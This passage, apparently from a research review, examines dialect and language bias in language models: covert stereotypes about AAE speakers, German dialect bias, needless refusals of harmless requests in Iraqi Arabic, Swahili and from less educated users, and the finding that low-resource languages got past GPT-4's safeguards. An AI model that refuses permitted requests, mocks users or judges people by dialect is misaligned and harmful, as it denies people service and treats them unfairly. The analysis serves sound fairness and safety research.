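In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues adapted the test to language models. They inserted a text into a phrase such as "a person who says ... tends to be" and recorded the probability of each trait as the next word. One AAE tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up", and its standard version begins "I am so happy when I wake up". Neither version mentions race. The researchers repeated the test with several wordings of the phrase, because small changes can shift a model's predictions.

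The score for each trait is the average log ratio that Barnhart and colleagues later used, taken over n pairs of texts:

q(trait) = (1/n) × Σ ln [ P(trait | AAE text) / P(trait | standard text) ]

With three pairs and invented probabilities for the word "lazy", the calculation looks like this:

| Pair | Probability after AAE | Probability after standard English | Ratio | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
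| 1 | 0.6% | 0.3% | 2.0 | +0.69 |
| 2 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 1.0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.2% | 0.25% | 0.8 | −0.22 |

The average score is about +0.16, so "lazy" is typically about 17% more likely after AAE. The score shows which person a model is more inclined to call lazy, but it doesn't measure how often users would read the insult. The word's probability never exceeds 0.6%, and a model writing freely would hardly ever call either person lazy.

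Hofmann and colleagues used 2,019 AAE tweets with standard translations. They also ran the test on unrelated tweets in the two varieties, because speakers of different dialects often write about different things. The two sets gave similar results, and the published averages combine them, so some of the difference in those averages could come from the tweets' topics.

### Traits, jobs and court decisions

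The study covered 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, all now old. The traits came from the Princeton Trilogy, a series of studies begun in 1933 that asked Americans to pick the five adjectives that best describe an ethnic group. "Ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid" were among the five adjectives that GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 linked most strongly with AAE. These adjectives were also among the top five that people chose for African Americans in 1933 and 1951, but people's choices have since become more favourable. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that the models' associations with AAE are more negative than any recorded human stereotypes about African Americans.

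That comparison is imperfect because the people in the Princeton studies answered openly about a named group, while the models reacted to a way of writing. People's reactions to AAE speech might also be more negative than their questionnaire answers.

The average score for occupations was −0.046, so the typical occupation was about 4% less likely after AAE. The occupations most weakly linked to AAE included psychologist, professor and economist, and the most strongly linked included cook, soldier and guard. An occupation's link with AAE accounted for about 19% of the variation in prestige between occupations.

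Hofmann and colleagues also set up imaginary trials in which the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant. The models convicted in 68.7% of cases with an AAE tweet and 62.1% with a standard English one. When the prompt described the defendant as guilty of first-degree murder, they chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases with an AAE tweet and 22.8% with a standard English one. The tweets were unrelated to any crime, and the models had to pick one of two words. A conviction rate above 60% on such evidence shows that the verdicts themselves are meaningless. Only the gap between the dialects is informative, and it might be smaller or larger with a real case file.

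### Prejudice or poor comprehension

Hofmann and colleagues tested whether these results could arise because the models understood AAE poorly or treated it as text full of errors. Neither texts with artificial errors nor texts in other dialects, such as Appalachian English, produced effects that could explain the results for AAE. Single features of AAE, such as habitual *be* or a missing *is*, were enough to evoke the stereotypes, and texts with more of these features evoked them more strongly. Larger models predicted AAE text better than smaller ones but showed stronger covert stereotypes. If poor comprehension were the main cause, they should have shown weaker ones.

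The housing study by Abdullah and Orji gives comprehension a larger role. They gave ten open models 260 statements in standard American English, AAE, Nigerian Pidgin and Nigerian Standard English, the variety used in Nigerian schools and offices. Each prompt described the writer as a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate. Negative adjectives were on average about 17% more likely after AAE than after the standard American version and 13% more likely after Pidgin, but 15% less likely after Nigerian Standard English.

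These effects are small. As a check, Abdullah and Orji replaced the dialect statements with trivial preferences, such as liking red or liking blue. The scores moved almost as much, so they put more weight on which adjectives rose. AAE raised "shady" and "unstable", whereas Pidgin raised "corrupt" and "lazy" for tenants and "foreign" for neighbours, which resembles stereotypes about Nigerians abroad. But Pidgin also made both "loud" and "quiet" about 40% more likely for a roommate, which looks more like confusion than a stereotype.

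The models used the most negative adjectives for the varieties they predicted least well, with a correlation of 0.92, but this is based on only four points, one for each variety. A language model also wrote the Nigerian sentences, which may have made the Nigerian Standard English unusually easy for other models to predict. Poor comprehension probably contributes to the negative adjectives, but it does not explain why the models use different insults for different dialects.

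### What human feedback changed

Hofmann and colleagues also replaced the dialect texts with prompts that named Black people directly. For these prompts, the strongest associations in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the two models trained with human feedback, were all positive, such as "brilliant", although their strongest associations with AAE were all negative.

To find out whether human feedback had caused this split, the researchers compared GPT-3.5 with its predecessor GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained without it. They rated how favourable each model's top five adjectives were, from −2 to +2:

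| Prompt | GPT-3, no human feedback | GPT-3.5, human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Names Black people | +0.22 | +1.05 |
| Contains AAE text | −1.15 | −1.03 |

Only the change in the first row was statistically significant. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that human feedback hides racism without removing it. They suggest that developers know about open racism and filter it out, while common preference datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of AAE and standard English alike. This is plausible because annotators will mark down an insult to Black people, but few of the comparisons they make involve judging someone's character by dialect.

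The comparison cannot prove this, because human feedback was not the only difference between the two models. OpenAI built GPT-3.5 on a later base model, trained partly on program code, and fine-tuned it on example answers. Any of these changes could have affected the associations. The comparison also detected no change for AAE across nine prompts, but a modest change in either direction remains possible. In their discussion, Hofmann and colleagues describe models trained with human feedback as having stronger covert prejudice, which this comparison does not establish. Barnhart and colleagues provide better support for their main conclusion. They tuned the same base model in several ways and found that its associations with AAE changed little.

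Newer models can also show the bias in their open answers. Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures*, tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a commercial model from late 2025, and two small open models on 15 pairs of statements, with one statement in each pair in standard English and the other in AAE. When Claude had to choose three of six adjectives for each writer, it chose "lazy" for 3 of the standard English statements and 10 of the AAE ones, and "intelligent" for 14 of the standard English statements and 7 of the AAE ones. When it had to choose whether each writer was a software engineer or a janitor, it chose janitor for 8 of the standard English statements and 14 of the AAE ones. The two open models showed little or no difference on the job question.

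The test is tiny, and some of its pairs are poorly matched. One pairs "I am exhausted after working all day" with "I be tired as hell after workin all day", which adds a mild swear word. The prompts also didn't let the models decline to judge. Still, the bias appeared in the models' visible answers rather than in small differences in hidden probabilities, so alignment had not removed even its open form.

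### Naming the dialect instead of the race

*Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) found that naming a writer's dialect increased bias, whereas naming a group should reduce bias if alignment mainly suppresses open prejudice. The study tested nine open models and GPT-5 Mini on seven regional varieties, including Bavarian, Alemannic and Low German. Every prompt described two writers, either by only naming how they wrote, for instance "in standard German" and "in Alemannic German dialect", or by showing a passage from each. The passages came from 350 dialect Wikipedia articles and their standard German translations, which GPT-4o produced and a native speaker corrected.

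In the first task, the model assigned each adjective in a list to either the dialect writer or the standard writer. The bias score is the share of the dialect writer's adjectives that fitted the stereotype, plus the share of the standard writer's adjectives that fitted its opposite, minus 1. If both shares are 80%, the score is 0.6. A score of 0 means no bias, and 1 means a perfect match with the stereotype. For the trait "uneducated", GPT-5 Mini scored 0.98 when the prompt named the dialect and 1.0 when it showed the dialect text.

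In the second task, models had to make recommendations, such as which writer should visit a career-fair stall for psychiatrists and which should visit one for farmworkers. GPT-5 Mini scored 0.91 on dialect text for the same trait, meaning it assigned the dialect writer the option associated with less education more than 95% of the time. These scores are extreme partly because models had to give each writer one of the options, and a model with only a slight leaning can make the same choice every time.

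Where the two conditions differed significantly, the models usually showed more bias when the prompt named the dialect (about 70% of the differences in the adjective task and 88% in the recommendation task). Bui and colleagues present this as contrary to Hofmann's result, but Hofmann's prompts named a race, which safety training is likely to cover, while the German prompts named a way of writing. As Bui and colleagues point out, developers concentrate on racism and sexism and largely overlook dialect. Both results fit the idea that alignment suppresses only the kinds of prejudice it targets. Neither tests the idea directly, since the German study did not compare models before and after alignment.

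The German researchers also tested whether the models were just reacting to strange spelling. They garbled the spelling of about half the words in the standard passages, and the models still showed more bias against real dialect than against the garbled text for every trait except friendliness. Larger models were usually more biased than smaller ones from the same family. In the recommendation task with dialect passages, the larger model was more biased in all 22 significant comparisons. Comparisons within a family are cleaner than those between unrelated models, and these also suggest that better comprehension does not remove the bias.

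Some of the associations are partly accurate. German dialects have more speakers in rural areas, so linking dialect with "rural" is not necessarily prejudice. It is still a poor reason to recommend a house in the country to a dialect speaker. Surveys find that people regard dialect speakers as friendlier. The models followed this stereotype in their recommendations, but they more often linked dialect speakers with unfriendliness when assigning adjectives.

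### Rating two writers side by side

The German prompts always presented two writers together, which may have increased the bias. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues tested this in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), using the 2,019 pairs of tweets that Hofmann's team had used. Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a mini version of OpenAI's GPT-4 saw the tweets either one at a time or in pairs and rated them from 1 to 5 on 12 traits.

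Even one at a time, the AAE tweets received worse ratings on nearly every trait, though the differences were mostly small or moderate. The gap in "articulation" was among the largest, with a Cohen's d of 0.59 to 0.69, and the gap in "determination" was below 0.2. Side by side, DeepSeek's effect sizes grew by 52% on average, and most gaps in the other two models grew as well. These are some of the average ratings when the models saw both tweets, with the standard English version first:

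| Trait | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4 mini model | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 3.01 / 2.61 | 3.13 / 2.82 | 2.89 / 2.30 |
| Articulation | 3.84 / 3.03 | 3.51 / 2.87 | 3.31 / 1.83 |
| Stupidity | 1.17 / 1.86 | 1.69 / 2.08 | 1.96 / 2.81 |
| Laziness | 1.43 / 1.72 | 1.76 / 2.14 | 2.12 / 3.02 |
| Determination | 3.01 / 2.79 | 3.48 / 3.20 | 3.03 / 3.00 |

The result matters for hiring and similar uses, where a model may rank candidates against one another. An audit that rates one text at a time could underestimate the bias in such a system. But in other versions of Llama, rating the tweets side by side did not consistently increase the bias unless the prompt also named the dialects.

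The ratings also mix judgements of the text with judgements of its writer. One AAE tweet in the study begins "He up stairs right now" and ends "its about to go down nite nite". Its standard version has conventional spelling and punctuation. A model that saw both gave them equal scores for intelligence but rated the AAE version 5 for incoherence and the standard one 2. Some people would also call unpunctuated text less articulate without thinking less of its writer. The gaps in the stupidity and laziness ratings are more worrying, because the form of a tweet is not evidence of either trait.

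Labeling tweets with their dialect reduced the bias of Llama and DeepSeek when the models rated tweets one at a time, but increased the bias of DeepSeek and the GPT-4 model when they saw tweets side by side. The strong effect of labels in the German study may therefore depend on its use of two writers. As in that study, the labels named the dialect, not the writer's race.

Llama's figures are also harder to interpret because it often refused to rate people. When shown single tweets, it declined 42% of AAE prompts and 39% of standard English ones, usually citing rules against profiling. It declined only 11% of prompts with two tweets, so its ratings in the two settings cover different sets of tweets. The refusals suggest that safety training led Llama to avoid some judgements of people without making the remaining ones fair.

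To reduce the gap between Llama's ratings of AAE and standard tweets, Kondapally and colleagues fine-tuned it to give each AAE tweet the scores it had originally given the standard version. When the model rated tweets one at a time, the gap shrank for about half of the 12 traits, though the paper is inconsistent about which ones. When it rated two tweets side by side, the gap shrank for four traits and grew for eight. The training examples contained only single tweets, so the model had no practice at treating two writers equally. Fine-tuning also cut refusals to rate single AAE tweets from 42% to about 5%, presumably because every training example included a rating. Telling the model not to let dialect influence its scores sometimes worked better than fine-tuning but was less reliable.

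### When models continue AAE in standard English

A model may also replace a user's dialect when it continues or edits their writing. For *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (July 2026), researchers split tweets in two and tested which version of the second half a model preferred. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", for example, five of six models preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room". Despite its title, the paper did not measure edits to users' text.

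The tweets came from a collection of 17,479, which Google's Gemini translated into standard English and then back into AAE. The table shows how often each model chose the standard English continuation:

| Model | After standard English | After AAE |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | 79.9% | 69.6% |
| Phi-4 | 79.1% | 59.9% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 71.0% | 56.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 61.0% | 55.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 49.5% | 49.5% |
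| Gemma 3 | 66.3% | 36.6% |

Most models adapted to AAE, but four of the six still chose standard English more than half the time. Mire and colleagues found that reward models score answers in standard English higher, which could strengthen this tendency, although the study of these six models did not examine the cause.

The percentages depend heavily on where the researchers split the tweets. When they split them another way, Phi-4 chose AAE after AAE 60.1% of the time instead of 40.1%, and Mistral's share also rose above half. The researchers attribute this to bad joins, because a continuation from the other version of a tweet could then repeat or omit words. They prefer a score based on log probabilities, which barely changed with the split. But this score adds up the preference for standard wording after both varieties, so a model that switches to AAE when the user does can still score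 badly if it gives standard spelling a higher probability overall. Gemma, the only model that clearly favoured AAE after AAE, had the worst score of the six.

Three native AAE speakers, all members of the research team, checked 2,000 of the translations. In 91.3% of cases, all three gave the same answer about whether the meaning had survived. The paper reports this as "91.3% semantic agreement", which is not the share of translations that were accurate. The three came from the West Coast and the Northeast or Mid-Atlantic, so none represented Southern AAE.

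The researchers also asked the models to label each tweet as positive, negative or neutral. They kept a tweet only if it received the same label in the original AAE and in the version translated back into AAE, and if the native speakers found that version natural. Even among these tweets, from 13% (Gemma) to 48% (Llama) of labels changed when the tweet was in standard English. A company that used such a model to sort customer complaints could treat the same complaint differently depending on its dialect.

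To reduce the preference for standard English, the researchers used activation steering, which changes a model's internal signals while it runs, without retraining it. They calculated the average difference between the signals after AAE and after standard English, then added it to the signals at the four layers that appeared to influence the choice most. On a separate set of 2,000 test pairs, the steered models chose AAE to follow AAE text 18 to 24 percentage points more often. Fine-tuning raised that rate by 6 to 12 points. Steering hardly affected the choices after standard English, and scores on tests of knowledge and mathematics changed by at most 2.5 points, but Phi-3 became noticeably worse at predicting standard English.

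After steering, the models still chose standard English in 34% to 50% of the AAE cases. The test may also be unreliable, because Gemma chose AAE after AAE 63% of the time in the main results but only 43% of the time in the test set before steering, a large difference for two samples from the same collection.

Human judgements of the models' own writing are stronger evidence that steering worked. Three native speakers compared steered and ordinary continuations of 200 AAE passages without knowing which was which. The steered version matched the writer's dialect better in 73% of their judgements, and the ordinary one did in 10%. They flagged 35% of the ordinary continuations as exaggerated or stereotyped AAE, and 5% of the steered ones. Steering therefore made the AAE more convincing as well as more frequent, which is an improvement only for users who want a model to write in their dialect.

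## When harmless requests are refused

A dialect speaker may also get no answer. Over-refusal benchmarks such as XSTest, with 250 handwritten prompts, and OR-Bench, with 80,000 prompts, consist of harmless requests that look dangerous. According to *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026), the XSTest research identified overreaction to particular words as a main cause of false refusals. If models react to words more than to meaning, changing the dialect or language of a request could make a refusal more or less likely. A model might treat an unfamiliar word as suspicious, or a translation might remove the word that would have triggered a refusal.

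Four studies address this question, with mixed results. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) added a short biography of the user before each question. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) compared one-line biographies with instructions in dialect. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Njuguna and Feng, 2026) translated whole prompts from English into Swahili. *Mizan* (Alseelawi and Aljumaily, 2026) tested models on Iraqi Arabic and Modern Standard Arabic (MSA).

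| Study | What differed | What stayed in standard English | Effect on refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poole-Dayan and colleagues | A biography, often in non-standard English | The question | More in one of three models |
| Haq and Saldías, biographies | One line about the user | The whole prompt | More in one of two models |
| Haq and Saldías, dialects | The instruction | The text to complete | Little change for AAE and fewer for Singlish, in one of two models |
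| Zhang and colleagues | The language of the prompt | Nothing | Fewer in Swahili, in one of two models |
| Alseelawi and Aljumaily | Separate questions in Iraqi Arabic and MSA | Not applicable | More in Iraqi Arabic, in one of 27 models |

In every row, only one model showed a clear effect. Refusals therefore depend at least as much on how the developer built the model as on the user's language.

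### Biographies of less educated users

Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B, which their developers have since replaced. They asked the models 1,817 multiple-choice questions, 1,000 from science exams and 817 about common misconceptions. They counted a reply as a refusal if it chose none of the options.

| User described in the biography | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 | Llama 3 8B |
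|---|---|---|---|
| No biography | 3.61% | 0.19% | 1.95% |
| American, more educated | 3.32% | 0.05% | 1.16% |
| American, less educated | 3.01% | 0.02% | 1.55% |
| Foreign, more educated | 3.77% | 0.02% | 0.6% |
| Foreign, less educated | 10.9% | 0.03% | 1.83% |

One of the less educated foreign users is Alexei, from a small Russian village, who writes "I speak English but not fancy, yes?" One science question was which bombs release a much larger share of their energy as heat than conventional ones. Claude told a less educated Russian user that it was not comfortable discussing explosives, and suggested talking about fishing or folk music instead. When the question came without a biography, Claude answered that these were nuclear bombs. It also declined to tell a less educated Russian user when in the menstrual cycle ovulation usually occurs. Claude probably wrote these refusals itself,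 because they mention details from the biography, which a separate filter with a fixed message would not do.

Non-standard English alone does not explain the refusals. The biography of the less educated American, Jimmy from Texas, says "my talkin' ain't always proper", yet Claude refused less educated Americans slightly less often than it refused questions without a biography. In a further experiment, the researchers wrote pairs of biographies that used very similar language and differed only in the user's education. For the Iranian pair, Claude's accuracy on the science questions was 94.8% with the more educated user and 69.3% with the less educated one. For the American pair, the figures were 94.1% and 91.7%. Refusals and wrong answers both lower these scores, so the scores do not measure refusals alone. But they suggest that what users said about their country and schooling mattered more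 than how they wrote.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues examined Claude's refusals and report that its language was also condescending or mocking 43.74% of the time with less educated users, compared with less than 1% with highly educated ones. Claude began one reply by saying it would speak in "simple, broken English". However, it answered the question in several of the published examples, including one that begins "A bar graph, Alexei". Either the 43.74% covers more than refusals, or the count of refusals includes answers in the wrong format.

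The researchers acknowledge that the biographies are exaggerated. Language models wrote most of them, and few people describe their village, schooling and hobbies before asking a science question. The design is less artificial for chatbots that remember users, because a detail from an earlier conversation could influence later answers without the user repeating it.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that human feedback may have caused the refusals by discouraging models from answering people whom they might mislead, but they did not test this. Developers had also tuned GPT-4 and Llama 3 on preference data, and neither model refused questions from less educated foreigners more often than questions without a biography. If preference data caused Claude's refusals, it must have been through something particular to Claude's data or instructions rather than human feedback in general.

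### Stating an identity or writing in a dialect

Haq and Saldías separated the two signals that Poole-Dayan and colleagues had partly combined. They selected 2,219 sentence openings that other researchers had taken from Wikipedia articles on gender, race, religion and politics. One opening was "Criticism of anarchism mainly focuses on claims of". Two open models, Google's Gemma 3 12B and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL 8B, had to respond in one sentence, and together produced over 24,000 responses.

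In three conditions, the user stated that he was a Black, White or Singaporean man and a sales executive. In two others, there was no biography, but the instruction was in AAE or Singlish. A final condition had a standard English instruction and no biography. Qwen never refused. These are Gemma's results for 2,201 prompts in each condition:

| Condition | Counted as refusals | Share | Explicit policy refusals |
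|---|---|---|---|
| Standard English, no biography | 100 | 4.5% | 5 |
| AAE instruction | 119 | 5.4% | 3 |
| Singlish instruction | 18 | 0.8% | 2 |
| White biography | 455 | 20.7% | 15 |
| Singaporean biography | 414 | 18.8% | 6 |
| Black biography | 637 | 28.9% | 7 |

The strongest part of the study is the comparison between the Black and White biographies, which differ by only one word but have refusal rates eight percentage points apart. The researchers ran Gemma on local hardware without a hidden moderation layer, so the difference must come from the model itself.

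Only 38 of the 1,743 counted refusals were explicit refusals on policy grounds. Nearly all the others were requests for the full prompt or for more context. Haq and Saldías call these "soft refusals" because the user does not get the completed sentence. They argue that if confusion alone explained these requests, they would not vary with the user's stated race. That is a good argument that race affected Gemma's behaviour, but it does not show that a safety mechanism was responsible, because asking for the rest of an unfinished sentence is a reasonable response. Explicit refusals, which are a more direct sign of a safety mechanism, were most common with the White biography.

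Haq and Saldías call their main finding a "dialect jailbreak", meaning that dialect gets a user past the model's safeguards. For AAE, this depends on comparing the AAE instruction with the Black biography. The AAE instruction led to 19 more refusals than the standard English instruction without a biography, a difference small enough to be chance. A Black user could therefore have avoided the extra refusals just as well by writing the instruction in standard English without mentioning race as by writing it in AAE. Only the Singlish instruction clearly lowered refusals below the standard level.

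Even that result depends on the wording of a single instruction. The researchers wrote one for each dialect with help from a language model and checked it against linguistic descriptions, not with native speakers. The AAE version includes "hit with a me a quick lil' one-sentence response", which looks like a typing error rather than a feature of AAE. The researchers justify the Singlish version by pointing to the particle *lah* and the omission of "I", but the published instruction has *leh* and keeps "I". All 2,201 of Gemma's responses were to that same Singlish instruction, and a different one might have given another result.

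The text that Gemma had to complete was also in standard English, so the experiment does not show how it treats a request written entirely in a dialect. Kondapally and colleagues came closer to testing this by using whole tweets in AAE. Llama 3.1 8B declined to rate the AAE tweets slightly more often than the standard ones, while DeepSeek-V3 and the small GPT-4 model rated almost all tweets of both kinds. These results give no sign that AAE bypasses refusals, although the request to judge a stranger's character was also unusual.

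The claim that dialect users receive "less sanitized" text also needs qualifying. Haq and Saldías used a classifier to estimate the probability, from 0 to 1, that each response showed low regard for the people it described, then subtracted the same estimate for the original Wikipedia text. The result was 0.006 higher for the AAE instruction and 0.016 higher for the Singlish instruction than for the standard English one. Most readers would not notice such a difference. They also left refused prompts out of this analysis, so the conditions do not cover exactly the same prompts.

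Their main example does not support the claim either. They report that prompts in dialect produced blunter answers about Jesse Jackson Jr., a former US congressman who went to prison. But in their table of responses, the statement that he was "convicted of corruption charges in 2013" came from Qwen after the standard English instruction, and Gemma's response to the Singlish instruction did not mention the case.

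Another study of stated identities also found large differences between models. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 open models, which were told to adopt one of 15 identities while doing simple tasks such as rating how offensive a text was. When rating offensiveness, Llama 2 13B refused 87% of the time and Llama 3.2 3B only 0.1%. Refusals fell in newer versions of Llama and Qwen but rose between the first and second generations of Gemma. A Black identity led to the most refusals on average (14.7%), but a white one came second (12.3%), which suggests that some models react to any mention of race. The experiment gave the identity to the model, not the user, so it supports Haq and Saldías only indirectly.

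Extra context can increase refusals even when it does not concern race. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* found that small models refused harmless requests more often when the prompt referred to legal authority. Part of a biography's effect may therefore come from adding information the task does not need.

### The same templates in English and Swahili

Zhang and colleagues changed the language of the entire prompt. They combined 50 sentence openings, such as "A [person] tends to...", with descriptions of social groups. Google Translate produced the Swahili versions. This gave 4,900 pairs, which OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had to complete in fewer than 30 tokens.

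GPT-5.2 refused 169 of the English prompts (3.4%) and none of the Swahili ones. Gemini refused none in either language. Of the 169 refusals, 104 concerned race or ethnicity. The paper gives a "refusal rate" of 17.8% for prompts about a "Black person", but this appears to be their share of all refusals (30 of 169). Each description appeared in 50 templates, so GPT-5.2 probably refused about 60% of the English prompts about a Black person.

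The researchers conclude that English words, rather than the meaning of the request, trigger the refusals. This fits the result, but they do not explain how they identified refusals. If they searched for English phrases such as "I can't", they would have missed every refusal written in Swahili. OR-Bench's original detector, for example, recognised only English refusals, and *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* had to add French and German phrases. Zhang and colleagues could settle this by having a Swahili speaker read GPT-5.2's answers to the Swahili versions of the 169 prompts.

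They also state that the difference in refusals does not depend on translation quality. But native speakers found grammatical errors and wrong words throughout the Swahili prompts. The translation used *Msikh* for "Sikh", for example, where the usual word is *Mkalasinga*. A model may fail to react to a group's name because the translation garbled it. This is less likely to explain the result for common terms such as "Black person".

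The prompts were also not clearly harmless, since they ask a model to generalise about a whole group. The judge, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, found stereotypes in 43% of GPT-5.2's English completions and 45% of its Swahili ones. On prompts about race, the share rose from 39% in English to 51% in Swahili. Most of that increase could be due to GPT-5.2 refusing more often in English. The published statistics imply about 600 prompts about race in each language. If the 104 English refusals were counted as free of stereotypes, excluding them would raise the English share to about 47%.

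On ordinary questions, the direction can reverse, with models refusing more often in other languages than in English. For *HealMed* (2026), a medical benchmark, experts in nine countries and regions checked translations of questions into eight languages. GPT-4o refused none of the 400 open-ended questions in English, but six (1.5%) in Swahili and eight (2%) in Zulu. The newer GPT-5.4 refused none in English, Swahili or Zulu, and one each in Portuguese and Japanese. Gemini 3 Flash refused none in any language. These results suggest that newer models have largely closed the gap, at least for medical questions.

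Difficulty with informal language might also increase refusals. In *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026), researchers asked models to rewrite hateful text without the hate. Some models wrongly refused far more often in Spanish. Text length did not explain this, and the researchers suspect slang or idioms but have not confirmed it. In *TukaBench* (2026), by contrast, models often refused close to half of all harmless prompts, and the clearer difference in African languages was that models deflected more often.

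### Questions about everyday Iraqi words

Alseelawi and Aljumaily built Mizan to test how well models handle Iraqi Arabic and Iraqi public life. Native speakers wrote and reviewed its 340 items, of which 265 are on an Iraqi track and 75 on an MSA track. Human judges have yet to score 150 items that call for free writing, so the results for the 27 systems cover the other 190:

| Track | Kind of item | Number | Refused by Claude Fable 5 |
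|---|---|---|---|
| Iraqi | Language comprehension | 50 | 6 |
| Iraqi | Knowledge of Iraq, and extracting details from official letters | 100 | 1 |
| MSA | Comprehension and knowledge | 40 | 0 |

Claude Fable 5, released by Anthropic in 2026, was the only system that refused any of these items. It refused seven questions about ordinary Iraqi words, including *hassa* ("now"), *khosh* ("good"), *jahhal* ("children") and *chaykhana* ("tea house"). It refused the same seven in three separate runs, including when the researchers allowed a longer answer, and both through Anthropic's own service and through an intermediary, so neither a lack of output space nor a temporary fault explains the refusals. Each time, the system returned no text and labelled the request a "cyber" violation.

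The refusals account for Fable 5's low rank among the leading models. It scored 77.3 on the Iraqi track, compared with 82.0 for Claude Opus 5 from the same company. If it had correctly answered the seven questions it refused, its score would also have been about 82.0.

Poor knowledge of Iraqi Arabic is unlikely to explain the refusals. Fable 5 correctly answered nearly every comprehension question that it did not refuse. The study reports that most models scored 14 to 18 points lower on the Iraqi track than on the MSA track, but for the leading models this gap mainly reflects the difficulty of extracting details from letters, not the dialect. Only the Iraqi track includes that task, and no system scored above 56.4 on it. GPT-5 scored 84.9 on the Iraqi track overall, so it must have averaged more than 99 on comprehension and knowledge.

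It is less certain that Iraqi Arabic itself triggered the refusals. The two tracks contain different questions, and the MSA track has only 20 on comprehension. If six refusals fell at random among the 70 comprehension questions, all six would be on the Iraqi track about 12% of the time. A stronger test would use many pairs of questions that differ only in whether they ask about a dialect word or its MSA equivalent. The refusals are clearly mistakes either way, because a question about a tea house poses no threat to computer security.

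### A filter separate from the model

The form of the refusals points to a separate safety filter, although Alseelawi and Aljumaily attribute them to safety training that did not include the dialect. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Refusals and fallback*, Fable 5 and several other Claude models have classifiers that can decline requests. If a classifier declines a request before the model writes anything, the reply contains no text, names a category such as "cyber" and records zero output tokens. If the main model had declined in words, as Claude 3 Opus did with Alexei, the reply would have contained text.

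The guide warns that the cyber category can also catch harmless security work, and advises developers to send a refused request to another Claude model, which can usually answer it. This fits the Mizan results, in which the other Claude models refused nothing. The paper describes two of them as lacking Fable 5's extra safeguards, but the guide lists classifiers for Opus 5 too. The difference in refusals may therefore come from how sensitive the classifiers are rather than whether a model has them.

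A company can change such refusals without changing the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version describes two products, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, with identical weights but different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, while Mythos 5.1, which has looser restrictions on subjects such as biology, is available to vetted organisations. Both learned from the same preference data, so if a classifier blocks a question in one but not the other, the annotators' preferences did not cause the difference. Anthropic also reports that it adjusted Fable 5.1's safeguards to block fewer harmless requests than Fable 5's did at launch.

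The seven refusals in Mizan are therefore poor evidence about the people who compare a chatbot's answers. They may still reflect a bias towards standard language in the classifier's own training examples. Earlier toxicity classifiers learned to flag AAE from tweets that people had labelled, and a classifier trained on few examples of Iraqi Arabic could also make systematic mistakes. To correct such mistakes, developers would have to add harmless requests in Iraqi Arabic to the classifier's training data, not to the main model's preference data.

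Speakers of standard varieties also run into these filters' mistakes. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when the testing company Artificial Analysis ran its general benchmark on Fable 5, the model handed about 8% of the tasks, mostly science questions, to an older Claude model. Fable 5 refused 3.7% of scored items in Mizan, but the tasks are very different, so we can't tell from these figures which users the filter affects more.

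### What users lose

An Iraqi user who asks about *khosh* and receives an empty reply is harmed by being denied service. The user can easily notice this harm and can often repair it easily by asking another model. An English speaker whom GPT-5.2 refuses also gets no answer, but if the request was to complete "A Black person tends to...", the refusal may have prevented a stereotype.

The same result can mean less protection for Swahili speakers. Whether that harms them depends on the request. Most people would want a model to answer a medical question in Swahili, but many would not mind if it declined to generalise about a race. If OpenAI made GPT-5.2 refuse the templates as often in Swahili as it does in English, Swahili speakers would get the model's caution but also its mistaken refusals of harmless requests.

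Access to information can also be unequal when a model refuses nobody. The Iranian with little schooling in the experiment by Poole-Dayan and colleagues often received a wrong answer or none to questions that Claude answered correctly for others. In *HealMed*, a language model scored ten models' medical answers from 1 to 5. The overall score was below 3 for 10% of answers in English, 47% in Swahili and 60% in Zulu. Many Zulu answers contained incorrect terminology, and 31% were partly or wholly in the wrong language. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash performed about equally well across higher-resource and lower-resource languages, so the problem was concentrated in the other eight models, which include free ones that clinics could run themselves. A Zulu speaker who used one of those was much more likely to get a poor answer than a refusal.

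## When harmful requests are answered: dialects, low-resource languages and mixed language

A model can also answer a harmful request in one language that it would refuse in another. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, reports a 2023 finding that translating harmful requests into low-resource languages defeated GPT-4's refusals 79% of the time, compared with less than 15% for high-resource languages. The gaps are mostly smaller and much less regular in current models. In some languages, many of the replies that are not refusals are still harmless because the model did not understand the request.

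### How researchers build and score a safety benchmark

A multilingual safety benchmark needs harmful requests in several languages, a list of harm categories and a judge that labels each answer. Researchers either translate existing requests or ask native speakers to write new ones. Translation keeps the content the same, so if a model's answers differ between languages, the difference should come from the language or from translation errors. Native speakers write more natural requests and can include local harms, but a model may do worse in one language because the requests in that language are harder.

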